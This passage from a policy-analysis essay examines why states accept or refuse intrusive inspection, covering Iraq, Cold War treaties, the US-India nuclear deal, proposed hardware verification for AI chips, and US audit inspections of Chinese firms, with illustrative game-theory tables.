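| W_oA = 7.5, with trade that continues regardless | 11.61 | 11 | No deal |

As the last row shows, the trade has to be conditional here too, because trade that survives a breach raises the value of breaking the deal as well as the value of keeping it. Money from a third state would work like conditional trade if it stopped when the deal did. Outsiders could even pay only B, because A could then concede less of what the two were disputing.

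On the model's assumptions, no payment between the two rivals can buy access to the most revealing sites, but new wealth that depends on the deal sometimes can. The claim that "no payment can buy access" is therefore too broad. The amounts are substantial, since a gain of 0.1 is a tenth of everything in dispute, every period. If inspection raised W_oA to 9, so that A could expect to win nearly everything, the trade conditional on the deal would have to be worth about 0.22 a period.

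### Iraq after 1991

Iraq is the most useful of Coe and Vaynman's cases here because it was offered valuable relief from sanctions. UN Security Council Resolution 687, passed in April 1991 after the Gulf War, required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The Arms Control Association points out that the resolution gave Iraq an incentive to disarm by tying the lifting of sanctions to disarmament. A UN commission, UNSCOM, would inspect the chemical, biological and missile programmes, and the IAEA would inspect the nuclear one. Before the war Iraq had imported 70 percent of its food, medicine and agricultural chemicals, so relief from sanctions was worth a great deal.

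The inspections had to be intrusive because Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear programme before the war and concealed most of its biological programme for years afterwards, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in 1995. But according to Coe and Vaynman, the places that inspectors most needed to see were also the ones Saddam relied on for his safety. He lived in palaces that were large enough to hide weapons work, and the Special Security Office both hid the weapons programmes and ran his personal protection. The United States was also helping his opponents try to overthrow him. The CIA infiltrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters.

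Captured recordings show Saddam's circle discussing whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime, and nearly all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved the palaces, the security office or similar sites. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had weapons to hide, mistaking a large D for a large H in the simple inequality. But Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them when sanctions ended.

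*Sanctions with Inspectors*, a book chapter based on captured Iraqi records, gives a different explanation. Iraq made large concessions to get the sanctions lifted, but gradually stopped believing that any concession would be enough. In 1991 Saddam ordered his chemical and biological stocks destroyed in secret, and admitted only to what he thought the inspectors already knew. By August he was complaining to his advisers that he had handed over everything and received "not even a piece of bread" in return. After the 1995 defection Iraq disclosed much more, but the sanctions stayed. From 1996 to 1998 he became convinced that they would never be lifted, and he ended the inspections.

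If that is right, q was close to zero, and no promise would have worked, however much it offered. The chapter accepts that the demands themselves threatened the regime, but mainly from 1998, when the Clinton administration made it clearer than before that it wanted Saddam removed and would keep the sanctions until that happened.

Each account explains something that the other explains poorly. Concern for Saddam's safety doesn't explain why Iraq hid old weapons programmes in 1991, since admitting to them would have revealed little about his bodyguards. Iraqi officials feared that every admission would bring more punishment, which fits the chapter better. But disbelief in sanctions relief doesn't explain why Iraq would resist visits to palaces more than visits to factories. Both problems arose because a government was trying to overthrow Saddam. It could use what inspectors learned about him,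 and it couldn't convincingly promise to relieve the pressure on him.

Iraq is weaker evidence for a security limit than Coe and Vaynman suggest, because it never had an offer that it both valued and believed. They argue that Iraq would have let inspectors go anywhere if the visits had not endangered the regime, and that there would then have been no war in 2003. But Iraq's refusals don't show whether Saddam would have opened the palaces to inspectors in return for a promise he trusted.

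### Treaties between the wars and in the Cold War

In the 1920s and 1930s the great powers agreed to limit large warships but not armies or air forces. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to how much outsiders could see without permission. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and spies or newspapers would report it, so the naval treaties needed no inspectors. Limits on armies or air forces would have required inspections, because conscription gave countries large numbers of trained men they could call up, and aircraft factories could switch from civil to military production.

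Britain resisted inspections because they would have shown how weak its forces were. The First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". This only partly fits the model, in which the danger is that the inspecting side will exploit what it finds, because disclosure can evidently do harm even when the inspector is a friend. One of Britain's main worries was that France, which it had promised to defend against Germany under the Locarno treaty, would stop relying on that promise if French inspectors saw the state of British forces.

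The Cold War cases are a better test because in two of them the problem eased and an agreement followed. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles and bombers, with inspections. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials privately doubted that they could accept the inspections either. By 1972 satellites could count missile silos, and the two countries signed the SALT I agreement without inspectors. The agreement limited launchers instead of missiles because satellites could detect launchers but could not reliably detect the missiles themselves.

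Intermediate-range missiles were harder to verify because their launchers could move at night. From 1980 to 1983 American negotiators asked for inspections at any time and place. As agreement came closer, officials in Washington realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same right in American factories, where they might learn about stealth technology and radar. The CIA wanted to drop inspections altogether.

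The solution was a narrower kind of inspection. One Soviet factory made both the banned SS-20 missile and the legal SS-25, which had identical first stages. American engineers developed an X-ray device for the factory gate that measured the second stage through the closed container. According to Coe and Vaynman, the device showed whether a banned missile was leaving and nothing more about the legal ones. Soviet officials later complained that its images were several centimetres larger than the agreement allowed, so they were evidently watching closely for any extra information it revealed.

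Soviet leaders had also come to expect less harm from inspections. When the Politburo discussed inspections of conventional forces in August 1986, General Akhromeev, the head of the General Staff, objected that foreigners would see how disorganised Soviet divisions were. The political leaders, who had come to think that inspections would embarrass the army without weakening the country, outvoted him. The two sides signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 1987. In Coe and Vaynman's account, the decisive change was that Soviet leaders expected disclosure to do less harm, and no payment for access was involved.

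Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. This shows that the cases are important, but it doesn't show how often secrecy was the deciding obstacle, because they chose the cases and each involved other disputes. Iraq is the only case in which a large outside benefit was offered in return for access. The historical evidence that disclosure blocks agreements is therefore fairly good, but the claim that payment couldn't have unblocked them rests mostly on the model.

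### Lowering disclosure instead of raising the payment

People who accept the security limit can still argue that negotiators should try to reduce what inspection reveals. An obvious way is to send a neutral inspector who reports only whether the state has complied. Coe and Vaynman consider this but note that a rival may infiltrate the neutral body, as the CIA did when it used UNSCOM, a UN body, to spy on Saddam.

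Another way is to leave the sensitive sites out, as India did in its nuclear agreement with the United States. Other countries had largely excluded India from nuclear trade since it set off a nuclear explosion in 1974. In July 2005 President George W. Bush promised to change American law and seek changes to international rules so that the trade could resume. India's prime minister, Manmohan Singh, promised in return to open more of its nuclear complex to scrutiny, according to Arms Control Today's *Bush, Singh Advance Nuclear Deal*.

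*Implementation of the India-United States Joint Statement of July 18, 2005* (2006), from India's Ministry of External Affairs, sets out how India would separate its civil nuclear facilities from its military ones and admit IAEA inspectors only to the civil ones. Between 2006 and 2014, India would offer 14 of its 22 thermal power reactors for inspection, counting those under construction, which would raise the inspected share of its thermal reactor capacity from 19 to 65 percent. The gain was smaller than these figures suggest, since the Congressional Research Service counted only eight of the 14 as additions.

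India kept inspectors away from its two fast breeder reactors, a type that can produce plutonium. It also excluded any facility inside a larger site of strategic importance, even if that facility normally did no strategic work. India alone would decide which of its facilities, present and future, were civil. In exchange, the United States made promises about fuel, including support for a reserve that would last the lifetime of India's reactors and a plan to bring in other suppliers if deliveries stopped.

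According to Frontline's *Hurdles ahead*, the plan met all the concerns of India's atomic energy department and fell well short of what the Americans had expected. The government assured Parliament that India would not be constrained in any way in building future facilities, civil or military (Parliament of India, 2006). The Belfer Center at Harvard records that in 2008 the group of countries that export nuclear technology gave India a one-time exemption from its rules, and the IAEA approved the inspection agreement.

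The inducement did win inspectors access to a nuclear-armed state that had stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But India opened only the facilities it could show without endangering its security. Inspectors at the civil reactors can confirm that nobody diverts the reactors' fuel to weapons, but they cannot tell how much material India makes elsewhere. Imported fuel could also leave more of India's own uranium for bombs. The Belfer Center later warned that one of India's breeder reactors, then close to starting up, would provide a new source of plutonium outside inspection.

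A similar agreement for AI might open commercial data centres to inspection and exclude military ones. This would be useful if the dangerous work could be done only in the commercial centres, but much less useful if a state could move the same chips or training run into an excluded building.

At the Copenhagen climate conference in December 2009, negotiators softened the review instead of excluding sites. The United States wanted outsiders to check whether large developing countries were limiting emissions as promised, which China regarded as an intrusion on its sovereignty. Hillary Clinton, the US secretary of state, announced that her country would help raise $100 billion a year for poorer countries by 2020 if all major economies accepted transparency. China accepted the Copenhagen Accord, under which developing countries would verify their own actions and report every two years. Foreigners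 could respond through "international consultations and analysis", under guidelines that respected national sovereignty.

The money probably had little direct effect on China. Todd Stern, the chief American negotiator, had already said that he didn't expect American public funds to go there. The Accord also tied payment to verification by requiring full international verification of actions that received foreign support. A country could avoid this requirement by paying for its own measures. A rich AI developer could similarly avoid external auditors by declining the subsidy.

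Both agreements reduced disclosure by reducing inspection, which also made violations harder to catch. In Coe and Vaynman's model, reducing inspection helps only if enough detection remains to deter cheating. The X-ray device at the missile factory was a better solution because it prevented most of the disclosure while still allowing inspectors to detect most of what they could before. AI researchers are trying to design something comparable.

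### Verification that reveals only compliance

An AI developer's most important secrets can be on the same chips that inspectors want to check. A rival that copied a model's weights during an inspection could leave the agreement and compete using the other side's technology. Ideally, inspectors would confirm that a training run had stayed within the agreed limits without seeing the model, the data or the code.

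In one design, from Harack and colleagues, narrow-purpose devices in each data centre would gather evidence of what the chips were doing. Because that evidence is sensitive, it would go to a separate data centre that both sides had inspected and trusted, where computers would check it without exposing its contents.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose adding a processor to the AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant casing, that would let others verify what the chip had done or could do. Companies already sell security modules with some of the necessary features, but Aarne and Petrie think these are probably not secure enough for rival states to rely on, because chip companies are in a hurry and their customers are poorly placed to judge security.

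The device could also be used for spying. A state that lets a rival's hardware into its data centres has to consider whether that hardware contains a backdoor, and Chinese officials have already raised this fear about ordinary American chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the two sides could design the processor together and justify every choice to each other. Alternatively, each side could supply its own processor, and the chip would lock if the two gave different results. Doubling the security hardware might raise its cost from, say, 5 to 10 percent of the chip's cost, which they consider bearable. Both sides would still have to trust the casing, and physical protection is a less settled field than cryptography.

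These methods are still at an early stage. Baker (2023) concluded in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that secrecy concerns could be reduced to a level that nuclear treaties had managed, but only after researchers developed secure and private ways to inspect chips. He noted that the United States and the Soviet Union had told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. In April 2025 Aarne and Petrie still described the guarantee processor as a proposal. In July 2025 Harack and colleagues estimated that several years' work was needed, though they thought existing hardware would be enough for some agreements. Their more private scheme would first require building and installing devices, and both sides would have to agree to a shared data centre.

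Protecting secrets may also take higher standards than catching violations does. Among other safeguards, Aarne and Petrie propose that testers take apart or closely examine one in every thousand finished devices. If a manufacturer had tampered with 1,000 devices, the testers would have a 63 percent chance of picking at least one of them. That is a reasonable defence against a state that wants to run a large forbidden project, which would need many altered devices. Stealing a model might take only one, and the testers would have a 0.1 percent chance of picking it.

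## Whether trade ties work by changing interests or by giving leverage

Devices that reveal only compliance are still years away, so for now a government that admits inspectors will usually lose some secrets and will want a reason to accept that. Trade with the inspecting country might provide one. In the inequality qP ≥ D + H, trade matters only if somebody makes it conditional on access. Some political scientists disagree with this account. They think trade gradually gives more influence to people who want good relations with the outside world, and that those people are readier to let inspectors in. Others think trade matters only when one side can threaten to cut it off.

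### Trade that changes what a government wants

The political scientist Etel Solingen developed the domestic-coalition theory to explain why some states gave up nuclear weapons programmes and others pursued them. In *Nuclear Logics* (2007), she attributes the difference to how leaders stay in power. Some rely on growth from exports and foreign investment. Their supporters include exporters and bankers, who would lose money if a weapons programme frightened investors or led to sanctions. Other leaders rely on the armed forces, state-owned companies and industries that could not survive foreign competition. These supporters lose much less from isolation, and some profit from it.

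Solingen uses this to explain much of the difference between East Asia and the Middle East. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan grew rich by exporting and have no nuclear weapons, while Iraq and Libya sought them under leaders who kept their economies fairly closed. Libya gave up its programme in 2003, after its government had started looking for foreign investment.

The theory may also help explain why Argentina and Brazil agreed to foreign nuclear inspections after resisting them for decades. In 1991, under presidents who were opening both economies to trade, the two countries created a joint agency to inspect each other and then agreed to admit the IAEA. But they had begun nuclear cooperation in the mid-1980s, when military rule ended and before most of the market reforms, so trade may be only part of the reason.

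*Sanctions, Statecraft, and Nuclear Proliferation* (2012), edited by Solingen, applies the same reasoning to sanctions and rewards. A single measure can help one domestic group and hurt another. For example, broad sanctions may ruin exporters who would favour a compromise and enrich smugglers with friends in the security services. Anyone offering an inducement therefore has to consider who receives the benefit as well as how large it is.

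Countries that trade a lot are also easy to threaten. In the mid-1970s South Korea wanted to buy a French plant that could have produced plutonium. The United States warned that it might withhold support for South Korea's nuclear power programme, and South Korea, which also depended on American troops, gave up the purchase. Its restraint fits a theory about threats as well as it fits Solingen's theory.

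### Trade that one side can cut off

Daniel Drezner expects trade to achieve less between rivals than between friends. In *The Trouble with Carrots* (1999), he argues that states hesitate to reward a rival because the reward may strengthen it in the next dispute. *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999) similarly argues that a threatened state will resist if it expects more disputes, since giving way may invite further demands. Such a state concedes only when refusal would cost it far more than carrying out the threat would cost the other side, and even then the concession tends to be small.

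In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explain that such unequal costs can arise because money and data often flow through networks in which a few hubs handle most of the traffic. A government with legal power over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or shut others out (the "chokepoint effect"). Governments have used SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks, in both ways. American officials obtained its data after the attacks of September 2001, and in 2012 SWIFT cut off Iranian banks that were under European sanctions. Governments keep this power only while users have no alternative to the hub.

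The two views make different predictions about a party that already enjoys the benefit.

| Situation | If trade changes interests | If trade gives leverage |
|---|---|---|
| The benefit grows and nobody threatens to remove it | Acceptance becomes more likely | Nothing changes |
| A credible threat to remove it appears | No sudden change | Acceptance comes before the deadline |
| The threat disappears | Acceptance continues | Acceptance may lapse |
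| A good substitute appears | Acceptance continues | Acceptance may lapse |

American inspection of Chinese audit firms is a good test because Chinese companies sold shares in New York for many years before anyone credibly threatened to stop them.

### Listings without inspection

An audit firm checks a company's accounts and keeps working papers that show what it checked. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit body, to inspect the audit firms themselves. Its inspectors read the working papers and interview the audit firms' staff. A 2002 law requires these inspections for any firm, American or foreign, that audits companies listed on US exchanges.

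China was the major exception. Fried and Groswald Ozery (2024), in *The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable (HFCA) Act*, describe how audit firms there refused to hand over their papers, saying that doing so could break Chinese secrecy and archives laws and put their managers in prison. Chinese companies still kept their American listings.

The lack of oversight became expensive around 2010. Hundreds of Chinese companies had entered the American market through reverse mergers, in which a private company avoids the usual scrutiny by taking over the listing of an American shell company. Many turned out to be frauds. In 2011 and 2012 more than 50 Chinese companies lost their listings or had to stop trading, and the combined value of the reverse-merger companies fell by 75 percent. Honest companies suffered too. If trade changes interests, those companies should have pressed Beijing to admit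 inspectors who could help investors tell them from the frauds. Some may have done so, but Beijing still did not admit the inspectors.

In May 2013 the audit board and Chinese regulators agreed to help each other obtain documents for investigations, but only where both countries' laws allowed it. Since Chinese law was the obstacle, the agreement changed little, and the board later said that Chinese cooperation had been insufficient. This was acceptance to the first degree, because China signed an agreement but did not provide access.

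The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, had somewhat more success when it sought documents about suspected frauds. China's securities regulator eventually let the SEC have them, and in 2015 the Chinese affiliates of the four largest accounting networks each agreed to pay $500,000 for the delay. Fried and Groswald Ozery call these token fines, each less than an average partner's annual salary. The SEC could have barred listed companies from using the firms, but Chinese state media reportedly boasted that the firms were "too big to ban".

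By late 2020, 217 Chinese companies worth $2.2 trillion were benefiting from having shares on the main American exchanges, but regular inspection had still not begun.

### The delisting law

The *Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act* became law in December 2020. It required the audit board to determine whether a foreign government was preventing complete inspections. If the board found such obstruction three years in a row, the SEC had to ban trading in the shares of companies that used the affected auditors. The board first found it in mainland China and Hong Kong in 2021, so a ban could begin in 2024.

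The law made the threat more credible because it left the SEC no choice. Delisting would hurt American shareholders, and a regulator free to decide might have backed down to protect them. China had good reason to expect that after 2015. Once the three years had passed, only Congress could have stopped the ban.

The threat covered nearly 170 companies worth a combined $1.5 trillion, according to the South China Morning Post's *US accounting regulator finds ‘unacceptable rate’ of shortcomings in mainland China audits*. China would have lost far less than that, because a company that leaves New York still has its customers and factories. Some controlling shareholders might even have gained. Fried and Groswald Ozery give the example of Qihoo 360, an internet security company. Its founders bought out American investors in 2016 at a valuation of $9.3 billion and listed the company in Shanghai less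 than two years later at more than $60 billion. A ban could have let other controlling shareholders do the same at even lower buyout prices.

Share prices give a better idea of the expected damage. *Will PCAOB's Access to Auditors of Chinese-Based Firms Reduce the Risk* (Crumbley, Grossman and Grossman, 2025) summarises a study of 2018 to 2020 by Donley, Legoria, Reichelt and Walton. The study found that Chinese shares fell after regulators' statements about blocked inspections and after steps towards the law. Shares in small companies listed only in the United States fell most, and the researchers found no such effect for companies also listed elsewhere.

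Hoitash, Hoitash and Krause found a similar pattern after the law passed. Companies that were short of money and might lose access to American markets did worse, while a second listing or an auditor the board could already inspect reduced the damage. Investors reacted badly to pessimistic statements from American officials but ignored reassuring ones from Chinese officials. Wei and Ghosh found that Chinese companies on American exchanges did worse than other Asian companies there from the introduction of the bill until the agreement on inspections, and did not recover afterwards.

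These studies support Farrell and Newman's point about substitutes, since the threat hurt the companies that had none. But they measure investors' fears, and Beijing may have had other concerns.

### The agreement of August 2022

Cooperation started before the formal agreement. In March 2022 the audit board opened investigations of two mainland audit firms and one in Hong Kong, and in April China's securities regulator began helping it obtain documents. In mid-March, after a steep fall in Chinese share prices, Vice-Premier Liu He had chaired a meeting at which officials promised to keep supporting listings abroad and reported progress with the Americans on audits.

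On 12 August five state-owned companies announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange: PetroChina, Sinopec, a Sinopec subsidiary in Shanghai, China Life and the aluminium producer Chalco. They cited low trading volumes and high costs. On 26 August the audit board signed a protocol with China's securities regulator and finance ministry. *‘A step in the process’* (Brasseur, 2022) reported that the board's chair, Erica Williams, promised complete access "with no loopholes and no exceptions".

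PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) sets out three tests of complete access. The board had to choose for itself which audit firms, audits and possible violations to examine, without consulting the Chinese authorities. Inspectors had to see complete working papers and keep what they needed. They also had to be able to question everyone involved in an audit.

The board had learned in 2013 that a signed agreement might achieve little, so it tested this one before declaring success. It chose to inspect KPMG Huazhen on the mainland and PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) in Hong Kong, and told neither the firms nor the authorities until after the signing. More than 30 staff then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong inspecting eight audits, including one they added after a firm gave them new information on the first day. They also had documents transferred in two batches, one halfway through and one at the end, to see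 whether China would meet both deadlines. China met both and removed nothing from the papers.

The eight audits came from categories China had previously kept closed, including large state-owned companies and companies in sensitive industries. On 15 December 2022 the board withdrew its 2021 determinations, which stopped the countdown to a trading ban. Williams said in the announcement (PCAOB, 2022) that the access was "only possible because of the leverage Congress created".

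The board had an incentive to praise Congress and to show that it had won everything it demanded. The protocol is secret. Fried and Groswald Ozery note that Chinese officials described it differently, emphasising their role in arranging the inspections and their involvement in interviews. The two descriptions may be compatible, since a Chinese official can sit in the room while an American asks the questions, but a witness may speak less freely with the official there.

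### What the inspectors found

The inspectors found serious deficiencies in all four KPMG Huazhen audits and three of the four PwC Hong Kong audits. In these cases, the board thought the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its work on the company's accounts or financial controls. The two firms audited about 40 percent of US-listed Chinese companies, according to Bamboo Works' *U.S. gives failing marks to independent auditors of New York-listed Chinese companies*. The board had said that the number and kind of problems resembled what it had found in its first inspections in other countries, so the results are poor evidence that China had been hiding anything unusual.

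The board then penalized several firms. In November 2023 PwC Hong Kong agreed to pay $4 million and PwC China $3 million because staff had shared answers to training tests on American auditing. More than a thousand people had done so in Hong Kong alone. A smaller mainland firm, Shandong Haoxin, paid $750,000 for faults that included falsifying an audit report. Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Board Chair Presses China Inspection Access on Last Day* (2025) reported that in July 2025 the board revoked the registration of a Hong Kong firm over its work for Luckin Coffee and two other companies. Luckin, a Chinese coffee chain, lost its American listing in 2020 after it overstated its sales.

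The law's effect on audits generally is harder to judge. Audits of US-listed Chinese and Hong Kong companies improved on three measures of quality after the law passed, and they improved more at private companies than at state-owned ones. But some companies responded by changing auditors. Crumbley and colleagues report that 24 of 174 Chinese companies whose auditors needed inspection switched between 2022 and May 2023, and that 15 of the 24 moved from auditors in China or Hong Kong to ones in the United States or Singapore. Some evidence suggests that reporting quality fell as companies made such moves, perhaps because a distant auditor knows less about the business. Fried and Groswald Ozery point out that even excellent audits would leave investors exposed, because insiders can loot a company after the auditors leave and American courts can't reach them in China.

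### Access in 2026

The inspections were still continuing four years after the protocol. The PCAOB must consider at least once a year whether any government is blocking its inspections, and its *Board Determinations Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act* showed no finding of obstruction in effect at the end of 2025. That December, the board completed inspection reports on the mainland firm Da Hua and on BDO in Hong Kong.

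Confidence in the agreement had fallen in Washington, however. In February 2026 the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, told a Senate committee that Chinese auditors would be one of the main concerns of the audit board's new members, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Chinese Auditor Oversight Set for Renewed Scrutiny Under Atkins* (2026). Roland (2026), in *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*, reported suspicions that China might be gaming the agreement. These were suspicions rather than findings, and the board had not restarted the countdown.

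In October 2026 the PCAOB's chair, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in mainland China, the first such visit by a head of the board since the agreement took effect, according to Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026). He watched an inspection in Shanghai and met the head of China's securities regulator and a deputy finance minister in Beijing. The 2022 inspections had taken place in Hong Kong, so by 2026 American inspectors were also working on the mainland. China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026) presents the visit as part of an effort to sustain the agreement.

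This is acceptance to the fourth degree, at least for the companies that remain. It doesn't show whether Chinese interests have changed, because the United States never removed the threat. Congress strengthened it in December 2022 by shortening the period before a ban from three years to two.

### American checks on exported goods

A second American threat the same year concerned physical visits. After an American company exports sensitive equipment, officials from the Bureau of Industry and Security may visit the buyer to confirm that the equipment is where it should be and is being used as declared. In China, the Ministry of Commerce has to arrange these end-use checks. The Bureau complained that the ministry prevented checks or delayed them, sometimes for so long that they became pointless.

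The Bureau already had an Unverified List of buyers it could not check. Exporters need extra paperwork to sell to a company on this list and cannot use the usual licence exemptions. In February 2022 the Bureau added 33 Chinese organisations. In October it set a policy of moving to put a buyer on the Unverified List if a government prevented a check for 60 days after the Bureau asked for it, and on the Entity List after another 60 days without a check. Exporters need a licence to sell to a buyer on the Entity List, and may well not get one. The Bureau also added 31 more Chinese organisations to the Unverified List that month, including YMTC, China's leading maker of memory chips.

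Beijing then allowed many of the checks. In December 2022 the Bureau removed about 25 Chinese organisations from the Unverified List after completing checks with the ministry's help, and in August 2023 it removed another 27. The Bureau had also removed several Chinese organisations on the day it announced the new policy, so some cooperation had begun before the October timetable. The February listings alone may have led to this earlier cooperation.

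Chinese companies had bought American equipment for decades, but this had not secured prompt checks. That changed after the Bureau began to penalise individual buyers, which again favours the leverage view. The checks were still narrow. Officials visited by appointment to see particular goods and had no right to search for anything else, and most of the companies wanted to keep their American suppliers. Cooperation also did not guarantee relief from other restrictions. In the same week in December that the Bureau removed the 25 organisations, it put YMTC on the Entity List, citing the risk that YMTC would supply companies already under American restrictions.

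### Why China agreed

The timing in both cases is hard to explain if trade works by slowly changing interests. China's economy became far more open over the two decades before 2020, but it still kept the audit inspectors out. China agreed to the protocol within two years of a law that threatened delisting.

Chinese politics in 2021 also shows little sign of a powerful group that favoured openness to American regulators. That summer the ride-hailing company Didi listed in New York, and within days the Cyberspace Administration of China, which controls the transfer of data abroad, began investigating it. Didi later gave up the listing. If a technology company as large as Didi could not protect its own listing, companies like it probably could not have persuaded Beijing to admit foreign inspectors.

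A defender of Solingen's theory could reply that companies had no reason to campaign for inspection until the law threatened their New York listings. The law may also have helped the securities regulator, which wanted to keep foreign markets open, argue against more security-minded agencies. In that case, the threat worked through domestic groups, which is close to the view of sanctions in Solingen's 2012 volume. Liu He's meeting is some evidence for this account. But without records of what Chinese officials said to one another, we can't tell whether companies and regulators changed the leadership's mind or the leadership simply calculated that delisting would be costly.

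The answer would matter to anyone designing a similar threat. In both cases, companies would suffer the penalty, but the government decided whether to admit inspectors. If threats work through domestic groups, a penalty on companies with no influence in Beijing would achieve little.

Threats were also unnecessary almost everywhere else. The audit board inspects firms in more than 50 jurisdictions, and mainland China and Hong Kong were the only ones that still systematically blocked it after Belgium signed an agreement in April 2021. Most of the others are friendly with the United States and had less to fear from sharing their papers with it. Expected conflict, which Drezner emphasizes, explains this better than the amount of trade does, since China traded more with the United States than most of them did.

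Another possible explanation is that China had little to lose. Auditors' working papers mostly cover things like cash, sales and stock, and they reveal almost nothing about missiles. But Fried and Groswald Ozery suggest that some powerful people may not want foreigners to see payments between businessmen and officials, and the files of a large internet company may contain sensitive data about its users. China can limit what foreigners see by controlling what goes into the papers. Since March 2023, a Chinese company that lists abroad has needed official approval before giving its auditor documents containing state secrets.

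China had little to lose by disclosing, but the threat still mattered, because China had refused inspection for years under much the same conditions. The case therefore shows what leverage can achieve when disclosure does the discloser little harm. Drezner would expect a rival to concede roughly this much. A threat to delist Chinese companies would probably not have opened a weapons laboratory to inspectors, and the case provides little evidence about whether a similar threat could open a data centre that holds a leading AI model.

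The most sensitive companies also left. Thirteen state-owned companies had American listings when the law passed, and none did by the end of February 2023. Not all 13 left to avoid inspection. The New York Stock Exchange removed four because an American order banned investment in companies linked to the Chinese military, and a railway company had announced its departure before the law passed. The other eight, including the five that announced their exit in August 2022, left without an American order.

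The companies left too late to keep all such papers from the inspectors. The eight audits inspected that autumn were generally for 2021 and included some of large state-owned companies, so China did open some files it considered sensitive. After the companies left, though, the American inspectors had no further reason to look at their audits. The result resembles India's separation of its civil and military reactors, except that the companies left the arrangement by giving up the benefit.

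### Substitutes for the American market

Alibaba, JD.com, NetEase and Baidu kept their New York listings and added ones in Hong Kong. Bilibili and Yum China, which runs KFC in China, made their Hong Kong listings primary. Shanghai opened a market for technology companies in 2019, and Beijing opened an exchange for smaller ones in 2021. Fried and Groswald Ozery think the Chinese government would like its largest technology companies to come home. If so, it could use the American law to force them out of New York by stopping the inspections, and then blame Washington.

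Most companies have stayed so far. By January 2024, the number of Chinese companies on the main American exchanges had risen to 265. Their combined value had fallen to $848 billion, but falling share prices can explain much of that. Many large companies can still turn to Hong Kong if they have to leave New York.

Cooperating with inspectors is worth roughly (r − a)(N − S) to China. Here N is the value to China of an American listing, S is the value of the best substitute, r is the chance that China loses the listings if it blocks inspectors, and a is the chance that it loses them even if it cooperates. China weighs this benefit against D, the harm from disclosure. In this invented example, N stays at 10 and D at 3.

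| Situation | r | a | S | Value of cooperating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulators are reluctant to act | 0.1 | 0 | 2 | 0.8 | Refuses |
| A law makes delisting nearly automatic | 0.8 | 0 | 2 | 6.4 | Accepts |
| Hong Kong becomes a good substitute | 0.8 | 0 | 7 | 2.4 | Refuses |
| Washington may delist the companies anyway | 0.8 | 0.5 | 2 | 2.4 | Refuses |

American politicians have pushed for stricter demands on China since 2022. A letter published by the Office of Senator Rick Scott complained that the Biden administration had failed to delist Chinese companies as the law required, although the law requires delisting only while inspectors lack access. congress.wiki's *Trusted Foreign Auditing Act of 2025* describes a House bill that would add a new category of concern, "compromised auditors", meaning audit offices under the influence of certain foreign governments. China could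 meet every demand in the 2022 protocol and still have auditors in this category.

The substitutes also help some companies much more than others. A company already trading in the United States generally needed a market value of at least HK$10 billion, or about $1.3 billion, to add a Hong Kong listing. In September 2022, more than 215 US-listed Chinese companies were too small to qualify. A trading ban would hurt these companies most, but Beijing probably cares more about Alibaba, which already trades elsewhere as well.

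The same may happen with goods. A Chinese factory that has lost an American supplier still has a reason to find a replacement after the Bureau takes it off the list, which is partly why China has been developing its own chips. Each substitute weakens the next American threat, including one made to secure inspections that matter more than audits.

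## The view that inducements backfire

Some critics of inducements think an offer can damage verification. This would be worse than an inducement merely losing its force. If Hong Kong replaced New York as a place to raise money, for example, the American delisting law would lose its force, but the United States would be no worse off than before it passed the law. The critics give three reasons for expecting damage. Paying a state that refuses inspection may encourage others to refuse. The benefit may help the recipient do what inspectors are looking for. Or the recipient may let inspectors in, take the benefit and cheat where they aren't looking.

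### Paying those who refuse

People who make the first argument often cite North Korea, which asked for new payments at several stages of its nuclear talks. Two states, A and B, are enough to show the logic. Suppose inspecting both is worth 20 to the inducing party, and inspecting only one is worth nothing, because neither state will hold back while its rival is not inspected. Each state loses 4 by accepting. The inducing party offers each state 6, due once both have accepted, so each would gain 2.

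But if A accepts and B holds out, B can ask for much more. The inducing party would pay B up to 14 rather than lose the whole agreement, and a payment of 14 would give B a gain of 10. If both hold out, assume the talks collapse. In each cell below, A's gain comes first.

| | B accepts at once | B holds out |
|---|---|---|
| A accepts at once | 2, 2 | 2, 10 |
| A holds out | 10, 2 | 0, 0 |

Each state wants to be the last to accept. If neither knows what the other will do, holding out is worth as much as accepting when the other accepts 20 percent of the time (10 × 0.2 = 2). At that balance point, each state holds out 80 percent of the time, so both hold out, and the talks collapse, 64 percent of the time, even though an agreement would have benefited everyone.

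The usual reply is that the inducing party should make everybody the same public offer and not change it. B would then gain 2 whether it accepted early or late, and would risk getting nothing by waiting. Cambodia's government used this kind of rule when it reserved export quota for factories that registered for monitoring.

The inducing party's main difficulty is sticking to its price. Once A has accepted, the inducing party would still come out 5 ahead if it paid B 9, and B knows this. If the inducing party promised to give every state any increase that one state wins, each extra 1 for B would cost it 2. The most B could extract would fall from 14 to 10, which would weaken B's reason to hold out but not remove it. A single price also wastes money when some states lose more than others by accepting. If B would lose 8 and A only 4, the price has to be at least 8 for both.

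The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the IAEA Bulletin (2005) describes as "a system of rewards and benefits", comes fairly close to offering fixed, public terms for joining. India refused to join and did better, because a 2008 exemption gave it nuclear trade on terms the treaty offers no state that joins today.

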